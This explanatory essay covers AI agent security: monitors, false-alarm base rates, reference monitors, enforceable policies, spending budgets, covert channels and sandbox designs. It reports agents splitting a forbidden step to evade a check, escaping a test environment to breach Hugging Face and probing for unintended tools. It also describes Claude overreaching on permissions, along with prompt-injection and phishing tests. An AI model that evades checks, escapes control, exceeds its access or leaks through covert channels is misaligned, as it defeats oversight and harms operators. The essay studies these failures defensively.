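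Anthropic commissioned an outside test of prompt injection from Trajectory Labs. In auto mode, none of the 720 attempts against each Claude model succeeded. This is weaker evidence for the monitor than it appears, because the models themselves resisted nearly all of the attacks. With the permission checks off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was still only 0.09%. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% in Codex's Auto-review mode, which has a model review risky actions, so the protection evidently made a larger difference for this more vulnerable model.

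By 12 November 2026, auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every Claude Code plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a monitor with a false-positive rate of 0.4% can raise mostly false alarms if harmful actions are rare enough. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) makes this argument about systems that detect break-ins to computer networks. It starts with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because false positives among the many healthy people far outnumber the true cases. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of ignoring how common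 the condition is.

For a monitor, the share of flagged actions that are really harmful is

P(harmful | flagged) = b · d / (b · d + (1 − b) · f)

Here b is the base rate, the share of all actions that are harmful. The detection rate d is the share of harmful actions that the monitor flags, and f is its false-positive rate.

Axelsson imagined a small computer network with 100,000 events a day, two of them break-ins. If a detector catches every break-in and wrongly flags one in 100,000 harmless events, about two-thirds of its alarms are real. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, only about 2% are real. Catching a larger share of break-ins barely improves these figures, because the false alarms come from harmless events, which far outnumber break-ins. Based on studies of power station and factory operators, Axelsson expected most people to stop trusting a system well before half its alarms were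 false.

The same calculation works for auto mode's original error rates. Suppose that 100 of an agent's 100,000 actions are harmful. With a miss rate of 17%, the monitor catches 83 and misses 17. It also flags 0.4% of the 99,900 harmless actions, or about 400. Of the 483 flags, 83 are real, which is about one in six. The base rate is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Harmful actions per 100,000 | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
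|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 400 | 2% |
| 100 | 83 | 17 | 400 | 17% |
| 1,000 | 830 | 170 | 396 | 68% |

Auto mode's first stage alone would catch 93 of 100 harmful actions but raise about 8,500 false alarms, so only about one flag in 90 would be correct. With the second stage added, it would catch ten fewer harmful actions but raise roughly 8,100 fewer false alarms.

How much false alarms matter depends on who handles them. In auto mode, the flag usually goes back to the agent, which tries another approach, so a false alarm leads to one retry. If the 483 flags went to a person who, like the testers, refused only 13.6% of the harmful commands, that person would stop about 11 of the 83 harmful ones. A reviewer who knew a monitor had flagged these actions might well be more careful, but would still have to dismiss about five false alarms for every harmful command.

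*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every alarm is costly, but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. The paper proposes "waiting-time policies", which specify in advance how security staff should respond to alarms.

An unflagged action, by contrast, is almost certainly harmless. In the example with 100 harmful actions, only about one in 5,900 unflagged actions is harmful. But one of the 17 harmful actions that went unflagged could still empty the customer table.

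### Sequences and written reasoning

An agent that works for hours can also do harm through a series of steps that would each pass a check on its own. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company built to work unattended for very long periods and first released only to some of its staff. Earlier models usually stopped when they hit a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one case it got past an automated security check by splitting up a forbidden step so that the check no longer detected it. OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reviews the agent's trajectory, meaning the full sequence of its steps. If the agent seems to be evading a restriction, the monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the session continue if it was a false alarm.

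OpenAI tested the monitor by rerunning a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI gives no detection rate, and the model did not necessarily repeat its earlier actions in the reruns. One missed action was a command to kill every process the model was allowed to kill on its machine, which had no effect only because it timed out. If that miss was rated low severity because of the timeout, the test overstates how safe the monitor is.

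OpenAI expanded its chain-of-thought monitoring after its agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The monitoring had concentrated on coding agents used inside OpenAI. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, it now also covers training and testing of the most capable models, and OpenAI aims to extend it to every workload in which a model has tools. The monitors check whatever reasoning is available, actions and sequences of actions for signs of deception, data theft, sabotage and attempts to get round safeguards.

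Anthropic's classifier deliberately ignores the agent's reasoning, but Anthropic regards chain-of-thought monitoring as a complement to it. The classifier may catch an action that breaks a rule even when the model hides its intentions in its reasoning, and chain-of-thought monitoring may reveal the purpose of actions that look harmless.

Chain-of-thought monitoring works only if the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that its GPT-6 Astra model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. The overview describes the model's own good behaviour as the main protection and monitoring as an additional layer. Assaraf proposes a decision record that does not depend on the model's reasoning. It lists which policy applied, what evidence the system considered and what happened next.

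### Damage before the stop

When a monitor works alongside the agent, the length of a harmful run depends on how quickly the monitor raises an alarm and someone responds. The number of actions the agent can take in that time is roughly

N = r · (t₁ + t₂)

Here r is the number of actions per second, t₁ is the time in seconds from the first harmful action to the alarm, and t₂ is the time in seconds from the alarm to the stop. At one action per second, an agent can take 1,800 actions during a 30-minute delay. Ten agents making the same mistake at once can take 18,000.

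OpenAI aims to notify its security and research staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting concerning activity. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If both steps took the full 30 minutes, the pause would come an hour after detection. An agent taking one action a second could take 3,600 actions in that hour, in addition to any it took before detection. OpenAI is working on a way to stop tests automatically if nobody responds. It says that if the current system had been running in July, it would have paged staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

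Detection within an hour may be soon enough if the agent does its damage gradually, such as by copying a large archive piece by piece. But that is too late to stop a single command that empties a table or a message that sends out a password. A leak can also leave nothing to investigate. Anthropic notes that when planted text has steered an agent into sending data out, the log may show only a successful, authorised request.

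Checking each action before it runs removes this delay, although whether the check really limits the agent depends on how the harness enforces it. The agent has to wait for each check, and the operator has to pay for it. This is partly why Anthropic's classifier starts with a quick stage and uses longer reasoning only for the actions that stage flags.

### When the harmful request comes from the user

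Many monitors check an action against what the user wants. That check fails if an attacker can get the user to make the request. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, the user's own message contained the instruction to send out cloud credentials, and Claude obeyed it in 24 of 25 runs. A monitor comparing the transfer with the user's request would have found no mismatch.

The employee had not understood the request, but nothing in the prompt showed this. The monitor would have needed to know that the employee had copied the prompt from an email and trusted the sender. Anthropic says a human contractor given the same instructions would have done the same thing. Better reasoning about the user's intentions would not have solved the problem, because the evidence of the deception was outside the session.

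A monitor can still catch such a request if it judges the effect of an action and disregards the user's consent. By August 2026, Anthropic had added "hard denies" to auto mode, which are actions the classifier is supposed to refuse even at the user's request, including sending code or secrets to outside destinations. But the classifier still has to recognise the transfer, and in the original tests it missed 5.7% of the artificial leaks. Users can also switch auto mode off, so a phishing email could tell them to do that first.

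### What monitoring can add

Monitoring can catch an agent misusing access it legitimately has. In one incident inside Anthropic, an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and Claude tried to grant a role with full administrative control. In another, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (the units in which a computing cluster runs programs) and to delete other pods that were running training jobs on hundreds of processors. Claude's permissions were evidently broad enough for it to make these attempts, but auto mode blocked them because they went far beyond the task.

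Axelsson distinguishes signature detection, which looks for known patterns of attack, from anomaly detection, which flags anything unusual for a particular user or machine. Anomaly detection can in principle catch both novel attacks and insiders abusing their privileges, but an attacker can gradually train the system to treat bad behaviour as normal.

A simple tripwire can also help. After the phishing exercise, staff at Anthropic shared the working prompt in Slack, the company's chat system, and someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. The researchers added a distinctive string of text to the thread so that they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

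Records of what an agent did also help developers fix it. OpenAI turned the failures of its long-running model into new tests, and found that models that did better on those tests also behaved more safely in use. It also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions as a run grew longer, so it trained the new model to retain them. The tests OpenAI ran before giving staff access to the model had revealed none of these failures.

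After the July break-in, OpenAI reviewed the reasoning, actions and outputs from millions of past runs. In a training run that had contributed to the main model involved, the model probed its surroundings for unintended tools more often as training went on. OpenAI traced this partly to tasks that had rewarded the model for getting past the intended limits. Blocking the route that the agents took to Hugging Face would not have removed this habit, and OpenAI is now changing its training to discourage it. The company acknowledges that by then its reviewers knew what kind of behaviour to search for.

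## Enforcement: when a check counts as a limit

Claude Code's auto mode watches an agent's actions and blocks some of them, so it looks like both a monitor and a limit. A spending cap also looks like both, because the software that enforces it has to check every payment. Two questions help to sort such controls. The first is whether the control judges the agent's conduct or restricts the effects the agent can have. The second is whether its guarantee still holds if a judgement is wrong.

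A password that opens only the test database restricts an agent's effects, and it holds even if everyone misjudges the agent. Auto mode's classifier evaluates the agent's conduct, so a harmful action gets through whenever the classifier misses it. But a control can examine conduct without depending on judgement. For example, software can block an agent from sending any message after it has opened a customer file, whether or not the message is harmful. A restriction on effects can also depend on judgement. Christodorescu and colleagues discuss systems that would predict an agent's permissions from the user's request. Even if the operating system enforced those permissions perfectly, a wrong prediction would put the limit in the wrong place.

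A deterministic control applies a fixed rule and always gives the same answer to the same input, while a probabilistic control is right only with some probability. Christodorescu and colleagues compare the two using the NX bit, a processor feature that stops a computer from running data as if it were code. They ask the reader to imagine building memory protection on an NX bit that worked only some of the time. A deterministic control's rule may still forbid the wrong thing, but an attacker gains nothing by repeating a forbidden action.

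A fallible judge does not weaken a limit if all it can do is refuse. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* proves this for agents that work under a ceiling set by the user. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) relies on a chain of inclusions:

Eff(a) ⊆ Req(a) ⊆ P ⊆ B

Here Eff(a) is the set of effects that action a has on protected resources, Req(a) is the authority the action requires, P is the agent's current authority, and B is the user's ceiling. The sign ⊆ means "is contained in", so every effect falls under the ceiling. A separate check tests whether the action suits the user's goal. If it wrongly refuses an action, the agent loses some useful work, but if it wrongly approves one, the effects still stay under the ceiling. A judge who can grant exceptions to the ceiling is more dangerous, because each mistaken approval raises it. The proof assumes that every effect on protected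 resources passes through the control and that the agent cannot alter the control.

### The reference monitor

Those two assumptions go back to *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The study reported that commercial systems could not support this safely because their designers had expected accidents rather than attacks. If experts hired to attack a system failed to break in, the owner still did not know whether it was secure.

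Anderson's panel recommended building systems around a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do. Despite its name, a reference monitor does not look for suspicious behaviour. It has to meet three requirements:

- It is always invoked. If some programs can skip the check, they become part of the security mechanism, and someone has to verify them as well.
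- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

Anderson tested the idea on a Honeywell computer whose hardware confined each program to its own area of memory. To read or write files, a program had to call the operating system, which mostly ran with that confinement switched off, so the hardware check was not always invoked. The operating system itself did not qualify as a reference monitor either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to verify and attackers had broken into it several times.

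An agent's system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places before the user's messages, meets none of the three requirements. No separate program checks actions against it, text that the agent reads later can override it, and verifying it would require verifying the whole model. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined four popular open-source agents and found that all of them put trusted and untrusted text in the same context. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports that specialists at AWS and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, advise companies to apply the user's own permissions when retrieving records, so that the model never receives anything the user isn't allowed to see.

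A model-based classifier can meet the first requirement if the harness sends it every action. It partly meets the second, since the agent cannot edit a separate model but may be able to sway it with carefully chosen text. It fails the third, because nobody can prove that a large language model will apply a policy correctly to every input.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) explains how engineers can still get a statistical guarantee from a classifier. They test it on known harmful actions and set its threshold so that its average miss rate stays below a target. The guarantee holds only if future harmful actions resemble the test cases, and an attacker will try to make sure they don't. If the classifier is weak, the only threshold that meets the target may be one that blocks everything.

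A policy engine on tool calls is an ordinary program that compares each call with written rules. The AWS and SANS specialists recommend that it refuse any call that no rule allows. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes an engine called ARM, which runs in a separate process from the model and checks each call against four layers of fixed rules. Any layer can refuse the call. ARM meets the first requirement only if the agent has no other route to its tools, which the paper assumes.

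A terminal can give an agent another way around a check. When an agent calls an email tool, the policy engine can read the recipient's address. When the agent runs a script called fix.py, the engine may have only the script's name to check, although the script could send an email itself. *Kairos* (2026) therefore places its monitor where data enters and leaves the agent's isolated environment. *Tether* (2026) monitors the requests that programs make to the operating system and infers actions from them, such as reading or uploading a file. The formal proofs for its policy engine cover only the rules, so a wrong inference could still lead to a wrong decision.

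Rules can also operate at too low a level. Browser agents work through clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about clicks cannot easily distinguish reading a page from buying something. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a system that applies its rules to the resulting web requests instead.

Even a policy engine with a proof of correctness can enforce only the rules somebody gave it. *Agenra* (2026) describes such an engine and points out that the engine also relies on outside information. If an attacker changes an address in the company directory, the engine may correctly follow its rule and approve an email to the attacker.

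An operating-system rule can bar the agent's account from opening a folder. The system then checks every attempt to open a file there, whichever command or script makes it, and the agent cannot change the rule without administrator rights. The third requirement, verifiability, is the hardest to meet, because modern operating systems are far larger than the one Anderson considered too large to verify. The guarantee therefore holds only if no bug lets a program bypass the check. The operating system must also actually apply the rule. In all four agents that Pirch and colleagues tested, the code that restricted file access ran with the same privileges as the code that processed input.

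### Which policies a monitor can enforce

Even a perfect reference monitor can enforce only some policies. In 2000 Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, analysed mechanisms that watch one run of a program and halt it when its next step would break the policy. Such a mechanism cannot see what the program will do later, or what it would have done with different data. Schneider proved that it can enforce only safety properties, which require that some bad event never happens. The term comes from program verification and has no special connection with AI safety. A policy P is a safety property if it meets this condition:

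If a run σ violates P, there is a step i such that σ[..i]τ violates P for every continuation τ.

Here σ[..i] means the first i steps of the run. Every violation of a safety property occurs at a definite step, and nothing that happens afterwards can repair it. "The agent never deletes the customer table" is a safety property, but "The agent eventually files a report" is not, because an agent that hasn't filed one yet still might. A monitor that can only halt the agent can therefore never detect a violation of the reporting rule.

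Schneider's example of an enforceable policy is "no Send after FileRead". The monitor only has to track whether the program has read a file. It allows both reading and sending until the first read, and after that it halts the program at any attempt to send.

Policies on information flow, which limit what outsiders can learn about a secret, fall outside this class. Suppose that the coding agent can read a confidential file about whether the company is for sale, and also posts a public message about whether the latest build passed or failed. The build passes in every case below:

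| | Company is for sale | Company is not for sale |
|---|---|---|
| Honest agent posts | "Passed" | "Passed" |
| Leaking agent posts | "Passed" | "Failed" |

If the company is for sale, the two agents behave identically. Someone who knows the code can learn the secret from the leaking agent's message, but the monitor sees only a correct build report. To detect the leak, the monitor would have to know what the agent would have posted if the file had said something else, which this run doesn't show.

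The rule "No Send after FileRead" would stop this leak, but it would also stop the honest agent from reporting the build. Schneider notes that monitors can't enforce an information-flow policy exactly and can only approximate it with a stricter one. The stricter rule also works only if its definition of "send" is complete, and a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure.

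A later paper by Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, analysed monitors that can halt a program or withhold an action and carry it out afterwards. These can enforce some policies that allow a run to be temporarily unacceptable, as long as it keeps returning to an acceptable state. For example, a monitor can enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" by holding each payment until the agent issues the confirmation. Ray shows that a gate which must allow or block each action immediately cannot enforce this policy. If it allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and if it blocks the payment, it may stop an agent that was about to confirm it.

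*Kairos* applies the idea to agents by holding some effects in a staging area before releasing them. If it refuses an effect, it has to tell the agent, which might otherwise carry on as if the action had succeeded. Some actions cannot wait this way. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot simulate sending an email, observe how the program handles the reply, and then decide whether to send the email. Their monitors also observe only one run at a time, so they cannot enforce information-flow policies exactly.

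### Leaks through permitted actions

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could run an untrusted program on private data without letting the program pass the data to anyone else.

Lampson described leaks through storage, such as a temporary file that the program's owner can read, and through legitimate channels, such as a bill whose amount encodes part of the data. He also described covert channels, which nobody intended to carry information. For example, a program can alternate between heavy computation and heavy disk use while another program reads the pattern from changes in the computer's speed. Similarly, a coding agent could encode a secret in the order in which it downloads permitted software packages.

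A program that cannot call other programs cannot leak information, but Lampson considered total isolation impractical. He proposed that the customer specify everything the program puts into its legitimate and covert channels, and that the operating system enforce the specification. Enforcement can use a lot of resources, so a customer willing to tolerate some leakage can instead limit how much information the covert channels can carry.

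Suppose that an agent may make r requests a minute, each to one of n permitted packages, and that an accomplice can see which packages it requests. The choices can carry at most

C = r · log₂(n) bits a minute

An agent that can request one of 16 packages each minute can leak 4 bits a minute through its choice of package. At that rate, it could leak a 128-bit key in 32 minutes, but a 10-megabyte customer file would take about 38 years. This limit therefore protects large files far better than short secrets. The calculation leaves out any information the agent could encode in the exact timing of its requests. Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system, so in practice a guarantee of confinement covers only the channels that somebody has thought of.

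### Human approval, rate limits and off switches

An approval step is partly a limit and partly a human judgement. It is a limit if the harness cannot run an action without an answer, whatever the agent intends. But the protection also depends on the person who answers, and most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command. That person in turn relies on the information in the request. Forrester's *Does Your 'Agent Governance' End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?* gives the example of an agent that recommends a supplier to a manager but leaves out a lawsuit and a failed quality audit.

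Software can enforce a rate limit without judging individual actions, since it only has to count them. But damage grows with the length of a run, so a rate limit caps the total only if something ends the run. The counter also has to count the right thing. In another of Forrester's examples, a company allows one message per customer per day, but five agents each keep their own count, so the customer receives five messages.

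An off switch stops an agent regardless of its intent, as long as the agent cannot disable the switch and the switch stops every process the agent has started. But it does not limit the agent until someone decides to use it. The AWS and SANS specialists recommend circuit breakers, which suspend an agent automatically when it crosses a set threshold. If the threshold is measurable, such as 100 deletions, no one has to judge when to stop the agent.

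Some harms continue after the agent stops. Schneider gives the example of a rule that nobody may lose access to a resource for more than a certain number of seconds. A monitor cannot enforce this rule by halting the program, because time keeps passing after the program stops. Similarly, if an agent has taken a website offline to repair it, switching off the agent leaves the website offline.

### One payment split into five

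Forrester gives the example of a company that limits each transaction to $1,000. An agent receives a request to pay $5,000 and makes five payments of $1,000. Each payment complies with the limit, so the full $5,000 goes out without a classifier error or a bypassed check.

Even a perfectly accurate check cannot enforce a daily spending limit if it is applied to each payment separately. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument with a purchasing agent that may spend up to $100 at a time and $250 a day. Three purchases of $90 on the same day each pass the individual check but add up to $270.

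A cumulative budget solves this by remembering what the agent has already spent. Ray's version allows a payment of v to recipient k on day w only if

spent(k, w) + v ≤ c

Here spent(k, w) is the amount already paid to that recipient that day, and c is the cap. If the cap is $1,000, the first of the five payments goes through because 0 + 1,000 does not exceed it. The second would bring the total to $2,000, so the software blocks it. "The total never exceeds the cap" is a safety property, so a monitor can enforce it exactly. The software does not need to determine whether the agent is trying to evade the rule. For the same reason, it would also block all but the first of five genuine $1,000 invoices from one supplier on the same day.

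*The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) simulates a group of agents with and without a shared budget. With limits only on individual purchases and their rate, the group exceeded its overall tolerance in all 300 runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average. With a shared budget added, it stayed within the tolerance in every run and used about 48% of it on average. The simulation confirms that purchases within the individual limits can add up to more than the tolerance, but it does not measure how often real agents overspend this way. The unused 52% also shows that a cautious budget can block purchases the company could have afforded.

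A budget has to track the right total. Under Ray's rule, the agent could still pay the same supplier $1,000 a day for five days, or divide the money among several recipients. Forrester describes systems that allow the payment process to run only once per invoice number. This prevents both, unless the agent can also create or split invoices.

Simultaneous payments can also exceed a budget. If $400 remains and two requests for $300 arrive together, both may pass because each is checked against the same $400. *AESP* (2026) prevents this by checking the balance and reserving the money in one step, with no other request in between. Muruaga likewise updates the damage budget in one indivisible step before each action.

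Delegation makes the counter harder to maintain. In *AIP* (2026), an agent can give another agent a token with a budget of 50 cents, but the software that checks the token does not add up what has been spent, so something else has to. A payment service that stops responding creates another problem, because the money may or may not have left the account, and releasing the reserved amount for another attempt could result in two payments. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) keeps the amount reserved while the outcome is uncertain. *Agenra* counts every approved attempt against the quota, even if it fails, which is simpler but can exhaust the quota early.

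A deterministic check may use a number that depends on judgement. In an example from Kurady and colleagues, an insurer requires escalation for any application with at least three significant problems. One application starts with four, but successive steps merge two conflicting addresses, remove an apparent duplicate and dismiss a discrepancy in floor area as minor. The final check works correctly, but it receives a count of one and does not escalate the case. Kurady and colleagues would recalculate the number from the original records, though somebody would still have to decide which problems are significant.

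A budget does not ensure that the money goes to the right place. *ActWithin* (2026) considers batches in which an agent may replace a payment with one of the same amount to a different payee. A cap on total spending does not prevent this, because the total stays the same. *ActWithin* adds a limit on how many replacements can go through, but an agent within that limit can still pay the wrong people.

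The table classifies the controls by these tests:

| Control | What it examines | What its guarantee depends on | Does it survive an error of judgement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Nothing, since it is only text that the model reads | The model following its instructions | No |
| Model-based classifier | Proposed actions and some of their context | Correct judgement of each action | No |
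| Human approval | The request as the person sees it | Accurate information and a careful person | Only while the action waits |
| Policy engine on tool calls | Tool names and the details of each call | Complete rules, correct lookups and no other route to the tools | Yes |
| Operating-system rule | Every attempt to use a protected file or connection | The right rule and a system without exploitable bugs | Yes |
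| Rate limit | The number of actions in a period | A correct shared counter and an end to the run | Yes |
| Off switch | Nothing until a person or a rule triggers it | A timely trigger and control of every process | Only with an automatic trigger |
| Limit per payment | The amount of one payment | Harm that does not build up across payments | Yes, for each payment |
| Cumulative budget | The running total for a payee, invoice or period | One reliable counter that tracks the right total | Yes, for the total |

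## Sandboxing: limits on files, processes and networks

A sandbox limits an agent's programs only while the sandbox is running and if someone has chosen the right files and connections to block. Anthropic reports that the standard isolation technology in its products has been dependable and that the failures came from permitted connections and from software its engineers built around the sandbox.

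### One command from start to finish

Suppose the coding agent runs the company's test suite through Claude Code on a Linux laptop. With sandboxing on, Claude Code starts the command inside bubblewrap, an open-source tool that restricts what a program can do. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, the command can by default read almost every file on the laptop but write only inside the project folder. The test runner and every program it starts inherit these limits, so a malicious library in the tests cannot replace a system program or edit the developer's start-up scripts.

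The limits on reading are much weaker. The command can read the database password and the keys to the company's other machines unless the developer adds them to a deny list.

To open a file or a connection, the command has to make a system call to the kernel, the core of the operating system, and the kernel can reject it. On Linux, a filter called seccomp can block a whole type of call, and Landlock can block a call based on the folder or network port involved.

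The command can reach the internet only through a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox that checks the requested host name against a list of approved domains. If a test tries to contact the production database, whose address is not on the list, the connection fails and Claude Code asks the developer, who can refuse, allow the connection once or allow it permanently.

In some sandboxes, everything a command writes to the project folder stays there after the command finishes, and the next program to open those files may run outside the sandbox. Other sandboxes discard the files at the end of a session or keep the changes separate until someone accepts them.

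Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains why file and network limits depend on each other. An agent with unrestricted network access can send out any key it can read. An agent that can write anywhere can tamper with a program outside the sandbox and use that program to reach the network.

Claude Code's sandbox covers only terminal commands and the programs they start. The built-in tools for editing files follow permission rules instead, and when Claude controls the screen, it works on the user's real desktop. Docker, a tool for running containers, does not work inside the sandbox, so developers who need it have to run it outside. If the sandbox causes a command to fail, Claude may ask to rerun it outside the sandbox. The user has to approve this, and a setting can turn the option off.

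### What an escape would take

A program restricted by Bubblewrap still runs directly on the host computer's kernel. A container gives a program its own file system and view of running processes, but it normally shares the host's kernel too. According to gVisor's developers, such a program is "only one system call away from host compromise", because a flaw in any call it can still make may give it control of the kernel that enforces its restrictions. Allowing fewer calls helps, but a developer has to know which ones the program needs. According to gVisor's introduction, this is extremely difficult for programs that nobody has seen before, and an agent writes such programs all the time.

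gVisor itself is a second kernel that runs between the program and the host. It handles the program's system calls, so the program cannot easily exploit a bug in the host's kernel. A virtual machine has a complete kernel of its own, and a hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, separates it from the host.

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) compares start-up times for these designs. Wang and Zheng benchmarked only Docker and their new sandbox themselves, so the other times are rougher.

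| Type | What an escape would require | Start-up time | What the operator gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox (bubblewrap) | A flaw in the host's kernel, or a rule that leaves a way out | About 30 ms | Tools that need wider access, such as Docker |
| Container (Docker) | A flaw in the shared kernel or the container software, or an overly generous setting | About 300 ms | Fast start-up, and the time spent maintaining container images |
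| gVisor | A flaw in gVisor's kernel and a way through the layer beneath it | About 200 ms | Some speed, and compatibility with some build tools |
| Small virtual machine (Firecracker) | A flaw in the hypervisor or the hardware | About 100 ms | Direct use of the host's programs, and computers without virtualisation support |

These delays matter because an agent may run dozens of short commands a minute. At 30 commands a minute, starting a new container for each would add about nine seconds of waiting, compared with about one second for bubblewrap. Reusing one container avoids most of the delay, but then each command can access whatever earlier commands left behind.

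A well-designed sandbox can still have a weak configuration. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026) reports that language models can find and exploit weaknesses that researchers add to a container. None of the models solved the hardest scenarios, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*

Operators can also put one kind of sandbox inside another, so that no single layer has to be perfect. The security company CrowdStrike runs agents that practise attacks in a process sandbox inside a container inside a virtual machine. CrowdStrike's *Secure Agent Harness Execution* acknowledges that the process sandbox cannot withstand an attack on the kernel, which is why the company never uses it alone. CrowdStrike says that none of its attack agents has escaped so far, but it sells security products and is reporting on its own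 tests.

### Sandlock's fixed rules and supervisor

Wang and Zheng designed Sandlock for developers' own computers, where containers are slow to start and users often lack administrator rights. It divides decisions between the kernel and a small supervisor program. Sandlock gives Landlock or seccomp any rule it can settle before the command starts, such as which folders the command may write to, and the kernel enforces that rule alone. The supervisor handles decisions that depend on what the command does, such as which server it tries to contact.

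If the supervisor approved a server's address and let the program continue, another part of the program could change the address before the kernel read it. Sandlock avoids this by copying the address, checking the copy and opening the connection itself with that copy. If it cannot decide safely, it refuses the operation.

The supervisor can also tighten the limits during a run. Installing packages needs the network, but running the tests may not, so the harness can withdraw network access when the test runner starts. Hostile code could hide the start of the tests by renaming a program, so the initial limits have to be acceptable even if the supervisor never tightens them.

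A developer can also split a job into stages with different limits. One stage can read the customer file without network access and pass a summary to a second stage, which has network access but cannot open the file. Sandlock does not check what passes between them, so a hijacked first stage could put the customers' details in the summary.

On a workstation with a six-core processor, Sandlock added about 5 ms to the start-up of a trivial command, while Docker took about 44 times as long as Sandlock from start to finish. Wang and Zheng also ran Redis, a database that handles many small requests:

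| Measure | No sandbox | Sandlock | Docker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redis writes per second | 75,500 | 75,200 | About 76% of the unsandboxed rate |
| Network round trip when the supervisor handles each message | 20 µs | 55 µs | 19 µs |

The extra 35 microseconds hardly matter for an agent that waits between a tenth of a second and ten seconds for a model's reply, though they would be noticeable in a program that exchanges thousands of small messages a second.

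Sandlock also passed all ten of Wang and Zheng's checks, which included attempts to read a forbidden file and contact an unapproved host. The checks show that the rules block straightforward attempts, but nobody in the test was trying to defeat the sandbox. Wang works for the company that develops Sandlock. He and Zheng say that it does not protect against kernel flaws, and they recommend small virtual machines when hostile customers share a computer.

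### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic uses a different sandbox for each of its three main agent products, depending partly on how well the typical user can judge what the agent is doing.

In the claude.ai chat service, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, with a file system that lasts only for the session. The code cannot access the user's computer. Anthropic mainly has to protect its own infrastructure and keep customers' sessions apart, and users never have to evaluate a command. The drawback is that Claude has no access to the user's file system and no permanent workspace.

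Claude Code needs more access because a coding agent has to work with the developer's files and tools. Anthropic expected developers to cope with Claude Code's original permission prompts, since they could read terminal commands and already installed untrusted packages several times a week. Approval fatigue appeared within weeks, and Anthropic added the process sandbox. The agent can work inside the sandbox mostly without interruption.

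In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84%. This figure measures interruptions rather than harm, and other companies' projects may need more exceptions. Still, fewer prompts should reduce approval fatigue, and the remaining ones are more likely to involve something outside the sandbox, where a decision has larger consequences.

Claude Cowork is for office workers, who cannot be expected to know whether a terminal command deletes temporary files or everything in a folder, so Anthropic wanted a boundary that does not depend on the user's judgement. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer, which can access only the folder the user selects and a folder of Claude's settings. Passwords and keys stay outside the virtual machine. The agent can still damage the selected folder, so Cowork offers a read-only mode and one that lets the agent edit files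 but not delete them.

In the first version of Cowork, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, and no program outside could grant it an exception. Claude Code does have such a program, and a tired user or a planted instruction could lead it to run a command without the sandbox. But whenever Cowork's virtual machine failed to start, the agent could not explain the problem. Anthropic therefore moved the agent's control loop outside the virtual machine, while the code the agent runs stayed inside. Anthropic argues that this reduced security only slightly, since the virtual machine still limits what that code can reach.

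Anthropic also moved locally installed connectors, which link Claude to other programs, out of the virtual machine because they were hard to audit there, updates could break them, and some needed a database or another program on the host. Administrators decide which connectors to allow, but each allowed connector can let the agent bypass the virtual machine.

### NVIDIA's mandatory controls

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists three controls that the company's red team, which attacks systems to find weaknesses, considers mandatory for coding agents:

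- Block network connections except to known destinations. Otherwise an attacker who hijacks the agent can steal data or open a remote connection and explore the machine directly.
- Block writing outside the project folder. Some files elsewhere run automatically when the user opens a terminal, so an attacker who changes one can run code outside the sandbox. Others determine where programs send data.
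- Block changes to the agent's configuration files, even inside the project folder. These files can define hooks, which are commands that run automatically at certain events and often run outside the sandbox.

The last control blocks an attack that the other two allow. A hijacked agent could write a malicious hook into the project's settings without leaving the project folder or using the network. If the developer then committed the file, it could affect everyone who copied the repository. InfoQ's *GitLab Warns That AI Agent Sandboxes Are Only as Secure as Their Network Access* (2026) describes the same pattern in attacks on several coding agents, where the agent stayed inside its sandbox but changed a file that a trusted program outside then acted on.

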